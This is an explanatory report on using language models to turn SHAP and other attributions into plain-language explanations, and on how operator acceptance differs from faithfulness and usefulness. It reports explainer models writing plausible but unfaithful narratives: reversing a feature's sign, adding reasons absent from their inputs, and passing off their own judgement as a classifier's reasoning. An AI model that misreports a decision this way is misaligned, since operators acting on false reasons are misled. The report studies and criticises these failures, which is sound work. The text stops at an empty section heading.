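# Language models as explainers of machine-learning decisions: what operator acceptance measures and what it misses

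## What is being explained, by what, and to whom

People in many trades now use machine-learning models to help with individual decisions, such as judging which pump is likely to fail, whether an applicant should get a loan, or whether a new route through an optical network will carry a clean signal. Most of these models are too complicated for anyone to read directly. Explainable AI, the field that studies why a model produced a particular output, has mostly supplied numbers and charts, which non-specialists struggle to understand. A newer approach gives the numbers to a large language model, which turns them into a paragraph of plain prose for the person who has to act. Readers often prefer the paragraph, but it takes evidence other than their preference to establish whether it accurately describes the model behind the decision.

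### Who sees what

The explained model is the machine-learning model that makes the decision, such as a fault predictor or a credit scorer. It takes in a row of measurements, called features, and returns a number. The explainer model is a separate language model that writes an explanation of the decision, called the narrative. The operator is the practitioner who must act on the decision, override it, or pass it on.

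A calculation on the explained model produces an attribution, a list of numbers giving how much each feature moved one prediction up or down. This list is often the explainer model's main source of information about the explained model. In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the name, value and contribution of the leading features, a note on how to read the format, and a line on what the model predicts. For a house-price model, one entry was a living area of 2,090 square feet with a contribution of about 16,382 dollars. GPT-4o never ran the price model, so it could not find out what price the model would have predicted for a smaller house.

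Other prompts contain more, but most of the extra material describes the case. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, generated narratives for people whom a model had scored unfavourably in credit, education and employment. Their prompt described the dataset, explained what the attribution meant, and listed the applicant's profile beside typical values for accepted applicants. It also gave the predicted probability, the decision threshold and the three largest contributions. The language model therefore had plenty of information about the applicant but very little to keep its narrative faithful to the scoring model.

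The person who receives the explanation needs it to do a job. In *Generative Explainability for Next-Generation Networks*, Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) built a chain for network engineers: a tree-based model that estimates the error rate of a proposed light path, an attribution, a language model and a dashboard. In the case they describe, the model rejects a route that looks sound by the usual engineering rules, and the engineer needs the reason to work out whether the model has detected a subtle pattern or made a mistake.

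Fraud analysts work in much the same way. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) studied them at an online merchant, without a language model. A risk model scores each purchase from 0 to 1,000. Software approves most purchases below 500 and declines those above 617, and human analysts review those in between. They look at the addresses, the items, the device and the card's history, then approve, decline or escalate the purchase. In some conditions of the study, they also saw the score and the six features with the largest attributions, coloured to show whether each raised or lowered the score.

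The analyst and the engineer each see the case, the score and whatever explanation of the score the system's designers chose to display, but not the model's computation. Rezaei and colleagues' dashboard shows the raw attribution next to the text, so a reader could compare them. But the text exists because readers find the attribution hard to use.

### The attribution, worked by hand

The usual attribution is a set of SHAP values. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases them on Shapley values from cooperative game theory, which divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. SHAP treats the features as the players and the prediction as the payoff.

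Start with no feature known. The best guess at the prediction is then the model's average output, the base value. Reveal the features one at a time and note how far the expected prediction moves at each step. Do this for every possible order and average the moves that belong to each feature. For feature i in a model with n features:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes feature i. The term v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. The base value plus all the SHAP values equals the prediction. Lundberg and Lee showed that SHAP is the only additive attribution with this property and two others: a missing feature gets a value of zero, and a feature's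 SHAP value never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

A small invented model makes this concrete. It predicts the risk that a pump will fail:

risk = 0.30 + 0.01 × (temperature − 60) + 0.05 × (vibration − 2) − 0.0002 × (hours since service − 500)

The pumps in the training data average 60 degrees, 2 mm/s and 500 hours since service, so the base value is 0.30. One pump runs at 70 degrees, vibrates at 3 mm/s and was last serviced 1,500 hours ago. If the features are revealed in that order, the risk goes from 0.30 to 0.40, then 0.45, then 0.25. If the hours come first, it drops to 0.10 before temperature and vibration raise it to 0.25. Because the formula only adds, each feature changes the risk by the same amount in all six orders. Those amounts are the SHAP values: +0.10 for temperature, +0.05 for vibration and −0.20 for hours since service. Lundberg and Lee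 give a shortcut for any linear model with independent features, which is to multiply the feature's weight by the difference between its value and the average.

Real models are rarely this simple. The model might also include a term of 0.004 × (temperature − 60) × (vibration − 2), which makes heat and vibration together worse than the sum of their separate effects. If the features are independent, the extra 0.04 appears only once both are known, and averaging over the orders splits it evenly. Temperature now gets +0.12 and vibration +0.07, but a reader can't tell from those two numbers that part of each comes from the interaction. This is why Rezaei and colleagues also gave their explainer model a table of pairwise interaction values.

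### A sign that an engineer would not expect

The hours since service have a negative sign in this model, so the longer a pump has gone without service, the lower its predicted risk. An engineer would expect the opposite, because seals and bearings wear.

The most likely cause is the maintenance records. In *Prescriptive maintenance with causal machine learning*, Vanderschueren, Verdonck and colleagues (2022) worked with more than 4,000 maintenance contracts and warn that such data reflect the maintenance policy in force when they were collected. Machines more prone to failure may have received more maintenance. In records like that, pumps that have gone a long time without service tend to be more reliable than recently serviced ones. A model trained on them can predict failures well as long as crews keep choosing which pumps to service in the same way, but it would be a mistake to conclude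 that skipping a service protects a pump.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A rule-learning system found that a history of asthma lowered the risk. The pattern was real in the data because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. The rule would have been dangerous if used to decide who could safely go home. The team's neural network predicted deaths more accurately than its logistic regression, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because they reasoned that it had surely learned the asthma rule too, and they could not tell what else it had learned.

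They caught the problem because one of the models was readable and because what they read in it was absurd.

### Four properties that come apart

Here are two narratives that an explainer model might write about the pump. The first can go by the name of the wear narrative:

> The risk of failure is 25%. The main concern is that the pump has run for 1,500 hours without service. Its high temperature and vibration add to the risk.

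The second is the literal narrative:

> The risk of failure is 25%, five points below average. High temperature and vibration raised the estimate by 15 points, but the long gap since service lowered it by 20.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what drove the explained model's output. The literal narrative is faithful, but the wear narrative reverses the sign of the largest contribution. Van den Bulck and colleagues call this a plausible falsehood, a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the attribution the explainer model wrote it from. The wear narrative omits the base value. A careful reader who knew that value could catch this falsehood, because three reasons for concern cannot add up to a below-average risk.

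Plausibility is how reasonable an explanation seems to its reader, whether or not it is true of the model. The ranking reverses on this measure, because anyone who has looked after pumps will accept the wear narrative and suspect a bug in the literal explanation.

Acceptance is the operator's favourable response, whether stated in a rating or shown by following the advice. Acceptance and plausibility usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. An operator may find the literal narrative baffling but still leave the pump running because 25% is under the site's limit. Another may find the wear narrative sensible but override the score because 25% seems low for a pump in that state.

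Usefulness is the measured effect of an explanation on how well people decide. Much research instead uses the word for an opinion. In the technology acceptance model, a theory of why people adopt information systems, perceived usefulness is a person's own perception of how much a technology improves performance (Davis, 1989). Rezaei and colleagues' usefulness score is also based on opinion, since two experts rated from 0 to 5 how much each text helped them understand the model. Like this report, *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes properties of the text from its effect on later decisions. The effect must also come from the explanation itself. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise an earlier trial with anaesthesiologists on this point, because it compared doctors who had both a prediction and an explanation with doctors who had neither.

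Suppose the plant inspects every pump with a risk above 35%. The hours' contribution is the only reason this pump isn't inspected; without it, the pump's risk would be 45%. An engineer who reads the literal narrative could notice that the low score rests on an old servicing habit and send someone to look. So the text that seems less plausible may be more useful. An engineer who reads the wear narrative might also send someone, but for a false reason, and if a bearing is failing, that visit would count as a good decision too.

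Better decisions by users don't prove that a model's explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give an extreme example, an imaginary system that highlights words in a text as its explanation. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and so make better decisions, even though every explanation is false by design.

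### True of the world, the model or the attribution

"Pumps fail when nobody services them" is a claim about the world, and probably correct. "The estimate falls as the hours since service rise" is a claim about the explained model, and it holds regardless of how real pumps behave. "Hours since service contributed −0.20" is a claim about the attribution. The wear narrative is persuasive because it presents a claim about the world as if it were a claim about the model.

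People also add claims that go beyond the attribution they are explaining. One of the hand-written sample narratives that Zytek and colleagues prepared for their system is about a pupil and adds that "male students tend to be more likely to fail". The attribution behind it covered only how far one feature moved one prediction.

For the pump, the claims about the model and about the attribution agree. They can disagree in other cases because SHAP values depend on how the analyst fills in the features that are still unknown. Suppose the temperature is known and the vibration is not. The analyst can draw the vibration from all pumps regardless of temperature, which gives interventional values, or only from pumps that run equally hot, which gives observational (or conditional) values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes this choice as often the most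 consequential in the calculation. Some of the experts it cites recommend interventional values almost everywhere, while others object that computing them requires running the model on combinations of readings that never occur.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between observational and interventional values depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model of five-year mortality on age, income, blood pressure and waist size, leaving out body mass index. Observational values still gave body mass index some of the credit, because it correlates with the other features, while interventional values gave it none. They then took a loan model, ranked each applicant's features by attribution and reset them to the average one at a time in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the ranking came from interventional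 values. In a third test, the observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined a simulated drug response. An operator who wants to know why this model gave this score is in the same position as the loan applicant, for whom interventional values worked better.

The same thing can happen in the pump example if the plant also logs the motor current, which rises with temperature but which the formula does not use. Observational SHAP values would attribute part of the risk estimate to the current. A narrative saying that high current raised the estimate would report the attribution correctly but misdescribe the model, because changing the current alone leaves the risk at 0.25.

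Rezaei and colleagues use "correctness" to mean agreement between the text and the underlying attribution, and Van den Bulck and colleagues likewise treat the SHAP values as ground truth. This agreement is useful to measure and can be scored item by item, but a text that agrees with the attribution is only as faithful to the explained model as the attribution itself.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

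Most of these terms predate the use of language models as explainers. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorted evaluations by who takes part and what they have to do.

In application-grounded evaluation, practitioners do the real task. In the pump example, maintenance engineers would decide which machines to open up, and the researcher would count the failures they prevented and the unnecessary visits they made.

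Human-grounded evaluation uses human participants but simplifies the task so that lay people can stand in for experts. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. In forward simulation, they get an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output. For example, the formula gives 0.40 for a pump fresh from service with average temperature and vibration. Someone who has absorbed the literal narrative should at least guess that the pump's risk is above average, while someone who has absorbed the wear narrative will guess that it is below average. An explanation's simulatability is how well readers can make such predictions.

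Functionally-grounded evaluation measures explanation quality without people, using a formal proxy such as how few features an explanation uses. One example is a program that checks whether the signs in a narrative match those in the attribution. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought such proxies were most appropriate once experiments with people had validated them.

Researchers still use these labels, though loosely. In *Human Grounded Evaluation of Large Language Models for Optical Network Automation* (2026), four experts rated explanations for correctness, scope and usefulness. Rating a text is a different task from predicting a model's output, and it is even less like running a network.

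The distinction between plausibility and faithfulness has a slightly different origin. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, separated descriptive explanations, which match the underlying model as closely as their format allows, from persuasive ones, which match it less closely to suit the reader. Herman worried that user studies favour persuasive explanations. If a reader's own theory of the problem is wrong, a study that asks for the reader's approval will at some point favour explanations that resemble that theory. Herman proposed producing a descriptive explanation first and then adapting it to the reader. Generating an attribution and then a narrative roughly follows this proposal, but nothing in the process limits how far the narrative may depart from the attribution.

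Jacovi and Goldberg, citing Herman, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. A recent survey by Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, still divides the evaluation of explanations under these two headings. To show how the two can differ, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a separate text generator, similar to those this report covers, that learns from human-written explanations how to justify a model's decisions. Its explanations are plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful. Current systems also give the generator an attribution to work from, which improves its information but still doesn't guarantee faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg add that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who reads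 one beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

They also hold that human judgement has no place in testing faithfulness, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. This argument applies only partly to narratives. A person with the SHAP values can check that a text has the signs right, and Rezaei and colleagues' experts did something similar. But nobody can tell from reading the text whether the SHAP values capture the model. An operator who has only the case and the narrative can check neither, so that operator's approval is evidence of plausibility.

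## How a language model produces an explanation of another model's decision

A narrative can be faithful only to what the explainer model had access to, except by luck. Some systems give the explainer model an attribution to put into words. Others let it run the operator's questions on the explained model and report the results. Others give it only the case and the decision, and it supplies the reasons itself. The resulting narratives can look similar, so an operator may not be able to tell from the text which method was used.

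### Putting an attribution into words

Rezaei and colleagues' optical-network explainer works from an attribution, as does XAIstories, which turns SHAP values into short narratives. The steps are easy to follow in Explingo, which Zytek and colleagues built on GPT-4o.

Explingo's Narrator prompts GPT-4o to turn the list of leading features and their SHAP values into a readable narrative. For the house with 2,090 square feet of living space, GPT-4o might write that this space raises the predicted price by about $16,400 and that the 983-square-foot second floor adds about $16,200.

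The sample prompt contains neither the predicted price nor the base value, so GPT-4o can't tell whether the model puts the house above or below the average price, or how much the omitted features contribute. It can correctly report only the listed contributions. In MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language*, Zytek says the role is this narrow because a language model that handles only the wording has fewer chances to introduce inaccuracies.

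Without further guidance the wording was stiff, as in one narrative's statement that the living area "contributes significantly to increasing the price by 16382.07 units". To make the style more natural, a user writes three to five narratives by hand for the Narrator to imitate. The team prepared nine small sets of narratives in different styles, using public data on house prices, school results, mushrooms and PDF malware. A program then generated further examples and kept only those that scored well on an automatic check.

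That check is the Grader, a separate set of GPT-4o prompts. It compares the finished narrative with the attribution and scores accuracy (whether the stated values and directions are correct) and completeness (whether every feature, value and direction is included). It scores fluency by how closely the text resembles the hand-written examples. The conciseness score is based on word count. After weighting, each score has a maximum of 4.

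Changes that made the narratives read better also tended to make them less accurate. With no examples to imitate, the language model produced narratives that got full marks for accuracy and completeness but only 2.5 for fluency and 0.9 for conciseness. Five hand-written examples raised fluency to 3.6 and conciseness to 3.7, but accuracy fell to 3.1. The best total, 15.0 out of 16, came from one hand-written example and three generated ones, with accuracy at 3.8. Zytek told MIT News that the more guidelines the team added to control style, the more likely the language model was to introduce errors.

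Some of the lost accuracy was due to the Grader, though. In one of the malware sets, every narrative scored zero for accuracy even under the two best settings. The hand-written examples there used phrases like "the larger file size", but neither the Grader nor the Narrator had a typical file size to compare with. When the Narrator wrote "larger", the word was either copied from an example or a guess, and it may have been right or wrong. An earlier prototype, described in *LLMs for XAI* (Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni, 2024), included each feature's average value in the prompt, which gives such comparisons a reference point.

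The Grader also failed a faithful mushroom narrative, which correctly reported that broad gills and a lack of odour had both raised the predicted risk of poison. Explingo speculates that GPT-4o may have been cautious because the subject was dangerous. It also suggests using the Grader as a guardrail that hides low-scoring narratives and shows the ordinary chart instead. A guardrail with this fault could hide the literal pump narrative and let through a false one that sounds more conventional.

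The team labelled 50 test narratives by hand for accuracy. The Grader gave the same label 96% of the time and caught 15 of the 16 inaccurate narratives. But the team had used the same 50 narratives to adjust the Grader's prompt until agreement reached at least 95%, so its performance on new narratives could well be lower.

### Running the operator's question on the explained model

A rewritten attribution answers only the question the designer chose in advance. An engineer looking at the pump may want to ask another, such as what the risk would be straight after a service. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, describe an early system for answering such questions.

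The operator types a question, and a language model translates it into a command that resembles a database query, written in a small programming language. Software runs the command on the explained model and its data, then inserts the result into a pre-written sentence. Commands can select a group of cases, change a feature, get predictions, rank features or find patterns in the explained model's errors. The language model does only the translation, and the software prevents it from producing a command that breaks the programming language's grammar.

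To answer the engineer's question, the command would set the hours since service to zero and request a new prediction. The pump formula gives 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.55, up from 0.25. The engineer would see that the model treats a recent service as a bad sign, which the explanation about wear hides.

This answer is faithful to the explained model because it is the model's own output on a changed input. It is a claim about the model, not about real pumps. TalkToModel's templates help make this clear by using the model as the subject of the sentence. In a sample conversation about diabetes, the reply is that the model predicts the disease for 53.2% of patients over 30, and for 69.9% if their body mass index rises by 10.

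Answers to questions about which features matter again depend on attributions and share their limits. TalkToModel computes several attributions, using SHAP and four settings of LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the explained model's outputs near the case. It then adds noise to each attribution's top-ranked features and picks the attribution for which this changes the prediction most.

The system is weakest at translating the operator's question into a command. The best version produced exactly the right command for 64% to 77% of test questions about credit, reoffending and diabetes, and for 24% to 51% when the question needed a combination of commands that was missing from the training examples. When a question is mistranslated, the operator gets a correct answer to a different question. A careful reader has some chance of noticing the error, because the reply restates the group of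 cases and the change.

People still did well with TalkToModel. Slack and colleagues recruited 45 healthcare workers and 13 machine-learning professionals, who each answered ten multiple-choice questions about a diabetes model, five using TalkToModel and five using a conventional dashboard of charts.

| | Healthcare workers, dashboard | Healthcare workers, TalkToModel | Professionals, dashboard | Professionals, TalkToModel |
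|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% | 62.5% | 100% |

The median time per question fell from 158.8 to 76.3 seconds. Among the healthcare workers, 73% said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel than the dashboard in future. Only 54% of the professionals said so, although every answer they completed with TalkToModel was correct. One professional wanted to look at the data directly and reach a conclusion without the system's help.

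A typical question was whether glucose mattered more than age for one patient's prediction. The scores therefore measure how easily people could get facts about a model from each system. Nobody had to make a decision about a patient, so the study did not measure usefulness.

Newer systems use tool calling, a mechanism described in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026). The language model writes a call with parameters, the surrounding software executes it, and the result can go back to the language model, which writes the reply. *Machine Learning as a Tool (MLAT)* (2026) applies this to trained predictors, which a language-model agent can call as it would a web search.

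The agent in *MLAT* is more flexible than TalkToModel but has fewer safeguards against error. It decides whether to call the predictor and extracts the feature values from material such as a transcript. If it misreads a value, the predictor returns a real prediction for the wrong case. The agent also writes the final text freely, so it can misreport the result or add reasons that the predictor never supplied.

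### Supplying reasons from the case

If the prompt contains only the pump's three readings and the 25% score, it doesn't show that the formula lowers the estimate as the hours rise. A language model asked for reasons would most likely use what is generally true of pumps and write something close to the wear narrative.

Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, tested how well reasons of this sort match the explained model. They trained two models to predict default on consumer loans, a logistic regression and XGBoost, a more flexible tree-based model. For each applicant, they computed an attribution for each of 24 features. They then gave GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash either the resulting ranking of features, or only the applicant's features, the loan's outcome and the predicted probability.

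When the prompt included the ranking, the language models copied it almost perfectly. In 3,000 outputs they made one mistake, changing a feature about delinquencies in the past two years to one about the past two months. The outputs listed only feature names, so they contained no signs or causal claims to get wrong.

Without the ranking, the language models had to name the four most important features themselves. On average, between 6% and 23% of their choices matched the attribution's top four, depending on the pair of models. Picking four of the 24 features at random would match about 17%. Two worked examples in the prompt raised the range to between 18% and 52%.

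Two of the language models did clearly worse than chance on the logistic regression, which suggests they consistently favoured the wrong features. Geng and colleagues think the language models relied on general ideas about credit risk. The reference ranking may also have contributed. The team multiplied each weight by the feature's value rather than by its distance from the average, so unless they had centred the data first, features with large typical values would rank high for nearly everyone.

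A language model can explain a decision better if the prompt includes examples of the explained model's behaviour. Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (*In-Context Explainers*, 2023) gave GPT-4 sixteen slightly altered versions of a case, with the explained model's output for each, and had it rank the features that drove the output. They labelled the features only with letters so that GPT-4 couldn't use its knowledge of credit or crime.

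GPT-4's rankings were about as faithful as LIME's when LIME also had only sixteen altered cases. With its usual 1,000, LIME recovered the ranking of a linear model almost perfectly. In another version, the prompt included a few other cases with rankings from an established method, and four were enough for GPT-4 to imitate that method. Its rankings could then be faithful only to the method, including any faults the method had.

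Some of GPT-4's replies to the plainest prompt were unusable. In a few of those, it wrote that it didn't have enough information to rank the features, which would have been the right answer with no altered cases in the prompt.

Rankings also leave out the direction of each feature's effect. A perfectly faithful ranking for the pump would put the hours since service first, then temperature and vibration, and both the wear narrative and the literal narrative fit that order.

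### A second opinion on oil wells

A language model's own judgement can end up presented as a classifier's reasons. For example, in *An Explainable LLM Agent Layer for Open-World Anomaly Detection in Oil Wells*, Lopes, Vieira and colleagues (2026) placed the language model Qwen3.5 after an existing pipeline that detects and classifies faults. They present Qwen3.5's justifications as the reasons for the classifier's decisions.

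For each stretch of well data, the agent gets summary statistics from four pressure and temperature sensors, such as the size, direction and speed of each change. It also gets a profile of every known fault, with typical readings, physical causes and related faults. When checking a label, it gets the proposed label too. The inputs that Lopes and colleagues list include no attribution and nothing from inside the classifier. The classifier also uses spatial features that the agent never receives.

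The agent's text can therefore be faithful to the sensor statistics and fault profiles. For example, the agent may correctly report that pressure rose at the bottom of the well and fell at the top, and that this is typical of a safety valve closing by mistake. But it cannot determine whether the classifier relied on that pattern.

In one test the agent checked 187 proposed labels. It accepted 100 of the 149 correct ones and rejected 28 of the 38 wrong ones. Of the labels it accepted, 91% were correct, compared with 80% of all the proposed labels.

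Lopes and colleagues created each wrong label by drawing another fault at random from the remaining six, rather than using errors the classifier had made. The agent accepted ten of these labels, and its justifications for them could not be faithful to a classifier decision because there was none. The researchers call the random draw conservative, but a real classifier is more likely to confuse faults that resemble each other, and those mistakes should be harder to catch.

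With no label to check, the agent ranked the right fault first among nine 35% of the time and in its top three 64% of the time. It was much better at noticing unfamiliar faults, flagging 90% of the stretches whose profile the researchers had withheld. But many of the names it gave these faults describe lost sensor signals, which often coincide with the start of a fault in this dataset. Lopes and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet compared the agent with SHAP or had experts audit its justifications.

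An engineer might still want the agent's assessment of the well. If it differs from the classifier's, the engineer has a reason to look more closely. The difference is informative because the agent assesses the well separately, which is also why its explanation can't replace an account of how the classifier reached its decision.

The monitoring system in *Detect First, Explain Later* (Kampourakis, Gkioulos and Katsikas, 2026) gives its language model much better evidence. An industrial plant's detector raises an alarm when readings break explicit rules, for example when a valve opens but the flow does not increase. GPT-5-mini receives the identifiers of the broken rules and information on how long the violations have lasted, and it must cite those identifiers in its text. An operator can look up each cited rule and compare it with the alarm. This is easier to arrange for a detector made of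 written rules than for a trained classifier, which has no list of broken rules to pass on.

### Which choices change the ratings

If access to the explained model matters so much for faithfulness, one might expect texts written without an attribution to get noticeably worse marks. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *From XAI to Stories*, tested this with forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. They varied four things:

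- the predictor: XGBoost, a random forest, a small neural network, or SARIMAX, a classical statistical model for time series;
- the explanation condition: SHAP values, LIME values or no attribution;
- the language model: GPT-4o, the much smaller Llama-3-8B, or DeepSeek-R1, which is trained for step-by-step reasoning;
- the prompting strategy: eight kinds, from a plain instruction to writing seven drafts and merging them.

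The study used SARIMAX only without an attribution and did not use DeepSeek-R1 with two of the strategies. This left 660 texts over three test weeks. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 served as LLM judges and scored each text from 1 to 5 on four scales. The table gives the share of the variation in each score that the study assigns to each factor. The rows come from separate analyses, so they don't add up to a total.

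| Factor | Accuracy | Relevance to lay users | Relevance to experts | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 20% | 25% | 50% | 38% |
| Prompting strategy | 14% | 12% | 4% | 8% |
| Predictor (without SARIMAX) | 0% | 12% | 2% | 2% |
| Explanation condition | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The choice of language model affected the scores by far the most. DeepSeek-R1's texts averaged 4.66, GPT-4o's 4.29 and Llama's 3.90. DeepSeek-R1 was also one of the judges, and averaging its scores with GPT-4's may not remove all of its bias toward its own texts. Merging seven drafts was the highest-scoring strategy at 4.44, but the plain instruction scored 4.35 and required generating only about a seventh as much text.

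Texts with SHAP or LIME values averaged 4.28, compared with 4.24 for texts without an attribution. Only relevance to experts improved reliably, from 3.78 to 3.97 with SHAP and 3.94 with LIME. For Llama, even relevance to experts did not improve significantly.

Texts written without attributions scored 4.49 for accuracy, compared with 4.53 for those with SHAP values, but this doesn't show that attributions hardly matter. The judges were told to check only whether a text correctly represented the information in its prompt, and not to penalise anything missing from that prompt. A text without an attribution could therefore earn full marks by correctly reporting the forecast, last week's consumption and the model's average error. Its prompt also asked the language model to help the reader understand why the predictor made its forecast, but for the machine-learning predictors it contained nothing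 about which features had influenced the forecast. The subject probably helped the language model write a plausible explanation anyway, since anyone can think of sensible reasons for a household to use more electricity in winter.

Even when the prompt included SHAP values, the language model added reasons of its own. In one published sample, the week of the year lowers the forecast by about 8 kilowatt-hours, and the model added that autumn weather may reduce the need for heating and cooling. The five SHAP values in that prompt sum to about 5 kilowatt-hours, but the forecast is 23 above the base value. The four features left out of the prompt must account for the rest, and the explanation omits them.

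When Lukassen and colleagues compared all four predictors without SHAP or LIME, the texts for SARIMAX scored lowest, at 4.10, compared with 4.39 for XGBoost. SARIMAX forecast better than the random forest and the neural network by the study's main measure, so poor predictions don't explain the low score. The team suggests that its coefficients are harder to put into everyday language. The SARIMAX prompts included those coefficients as part of the full statistical summary of the fitted model. They were the only prompts in this comparison that described how the predictor worked, yet they produced the lowest-rated texts.

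## How acceptance by operators is measured

Language models gave the ratings in that experiment, but most claims that operators accept narratives rest on what people have told researchers. People rate a text for clarity or trust, choose between two formats, say whether they would use the system, or judge whether the text is correct. Some researchers also record whether people follow the explained model's advice. High scores on these measures support different conclusions, and it matters a lot who gave them, because few of the raters are operators.

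### Ratings of understanding and trust

Researchers usually measure acceptance by asking operators to rate their agreement with a statement on a scale from 1 to 5. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) used one statement for perceived understanding ("I understand how the model works") and one for perceived trust in the model's prediction. They pre-registered the experiment, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data.

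In one study, 128 paid participants recruited through the online platform Prolific each saw seven charts explaining models that predicted such things as credit risk, bike rentals and faulty circuit boards. They rated every chart twice, once alone and once beside a text that GPT-5.6 Sol had written from the image of the chart and some background on the model. With the text, average perceived understanding rose by 0.35 points, to 3.96, and average perceived trust by 0.26 points, to 4.01. Both rose in all seven scenarios. The gains were about the same among the 75 participants who passed every attention and honesty check, and slightly larger in an earlier sample of 63 people who read texts by GPT-4o.

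This is good evidence that adding a text makes people feel they understand a model better. It doesn't show whether they do, because Truss and colleagues tested neither comprehension nor behaviour. In their statistical analysis, almost all of the gain in trust went along with the gain in perceived understanding. They suggest that the text may have helped people grasp the chart, or that a logical-sounding text may have given them an illusion of understanding, and their data fit both explanations.

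It is also hard to tell which part of the text raised the ratings. People in the chart-only condition had no guide to reading the chart, so a fixed caption written by a person might have helped them as much. The prompt also required GPT-5.6 Sol to end with the benefits for real users and to include accuracy improvements from the source studies. For the circuit board, the text therefore reported that heatmaps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%, which is a reason to trust heatmaps in general but explains nothing about the board in the picture. That scenario had the largest gain in perceived understanding, at 0.53 points, and one of the two largest gains in trust.

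A better test of understanding uses questions with right answers. *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) reports four surveys on XAIstories. In one, lay people answered questions about a credit model using either a GPT-4 narrative or a SHAP chart. They picked the best one-sentence summary of why an applicant had scored well or badly, and said how the decision would probably change if two features rose or fell. People with the narratives answered correctly significantly more often. This shows that people can extract information from a narrative, which a clarity rating does not show. But one question only required them to pick the statement that matched the narrative or chart on the screen, which they could do even if the narrative misreported the model.

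### Preference between formats

People can also compare two explanations instead of rating one. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) showed two explanations of why a product review was classified as fake or genuine to 166 people with online shopping experience. One was a short text by ChatGPT 5.0, and the other was the review itself with the influential words coloured. Participants compared the two on 13 statements, such as "The explanation increased my trust in the system's decision", using a scale from −2 (word highlighting much better) to +2 (text much better).

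The text scored better on all six qualities these statements covered. Its average lead was +1.33 for satisfaction, +1.31 for understandability and +1.22 for trust. The smallest lead was +0.83, for mental effort.

However, the six ratings may not measure six separate qualities. Satisfaction and understandability scores had a correlation of 0.99, and trust and decision support scores 0.96, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Naveed and colleagues attribute this to a halo effect, in which a general liking influences the answer to every question. Only the mental effort scores were clearly distinct from the rest. Researchers who report that operators found a narrative clearer, more trustworthy and more helpful may therefore have measured the same attitude three times.

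A high preference score also depends on what the explanation is compared with. Naveed and colleagues argue that coloured words suit this task badly, since fake and genuine reviews use much the same vocabulary. The two explanations also described different models. The coloured words came from a trained classifier, while ChatGPT classified the reviews itself and explained its own answers. Its prompt drew on the cues that ten interviewees had used to spot fake reviews, and the researchers say they did not aim to reproduce the classifier's internal logic. A second prompt asked for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation". One of the three statements used to score understandability was that the explanation made the AI's decision-making more transparent, but participants had no way of knowing whether it did.

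In one of their surveys, Martens and colleagues used participants' own guesses as the standard of comparison. Lay participants looked at pictures that an image classifier had got wrong, wrote two lines on what might have caused each mistake, and then compared their explanation with GPT-4's. More than 75% found GPT-4's at least as convincing as their own.

In another of the surveys, over 90% of lay readers found narratives written from SHAP values convincing. These readers saw a description of the features but not the SHAP values, so they could not have noticed if a narrative reversed the sign of one. The prompt called for a "plausible, fluent story" about why the model could have made its prediction, so the 90% is mainly evidence that GPT-4 followed the prompt. The prompt also included whether the prediction was correct, which nobody would know when making a live decision.

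### Willingness to use

Martens and colleagues showed the same narratives to data scientists, along with the SHAP values and a chart of them. Of the data scientists, 83% said they were likely to use the narratives to explain predictions to a general audience. This suggests demand for such a tool among people who have to explain models to others. It is weaker evidence about the people who receive the explanations. The researchers also recruited the data scientists from their own network.

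People's stated willingness to use a tool is also a poor guide to how well it serves them. The machine-learning professionals answered more accurately with TalkToModel than the healthcare workers did, but a smaller share of the professionals said they would choose it over the dashboard.

### Experts' verdicts of "correct"

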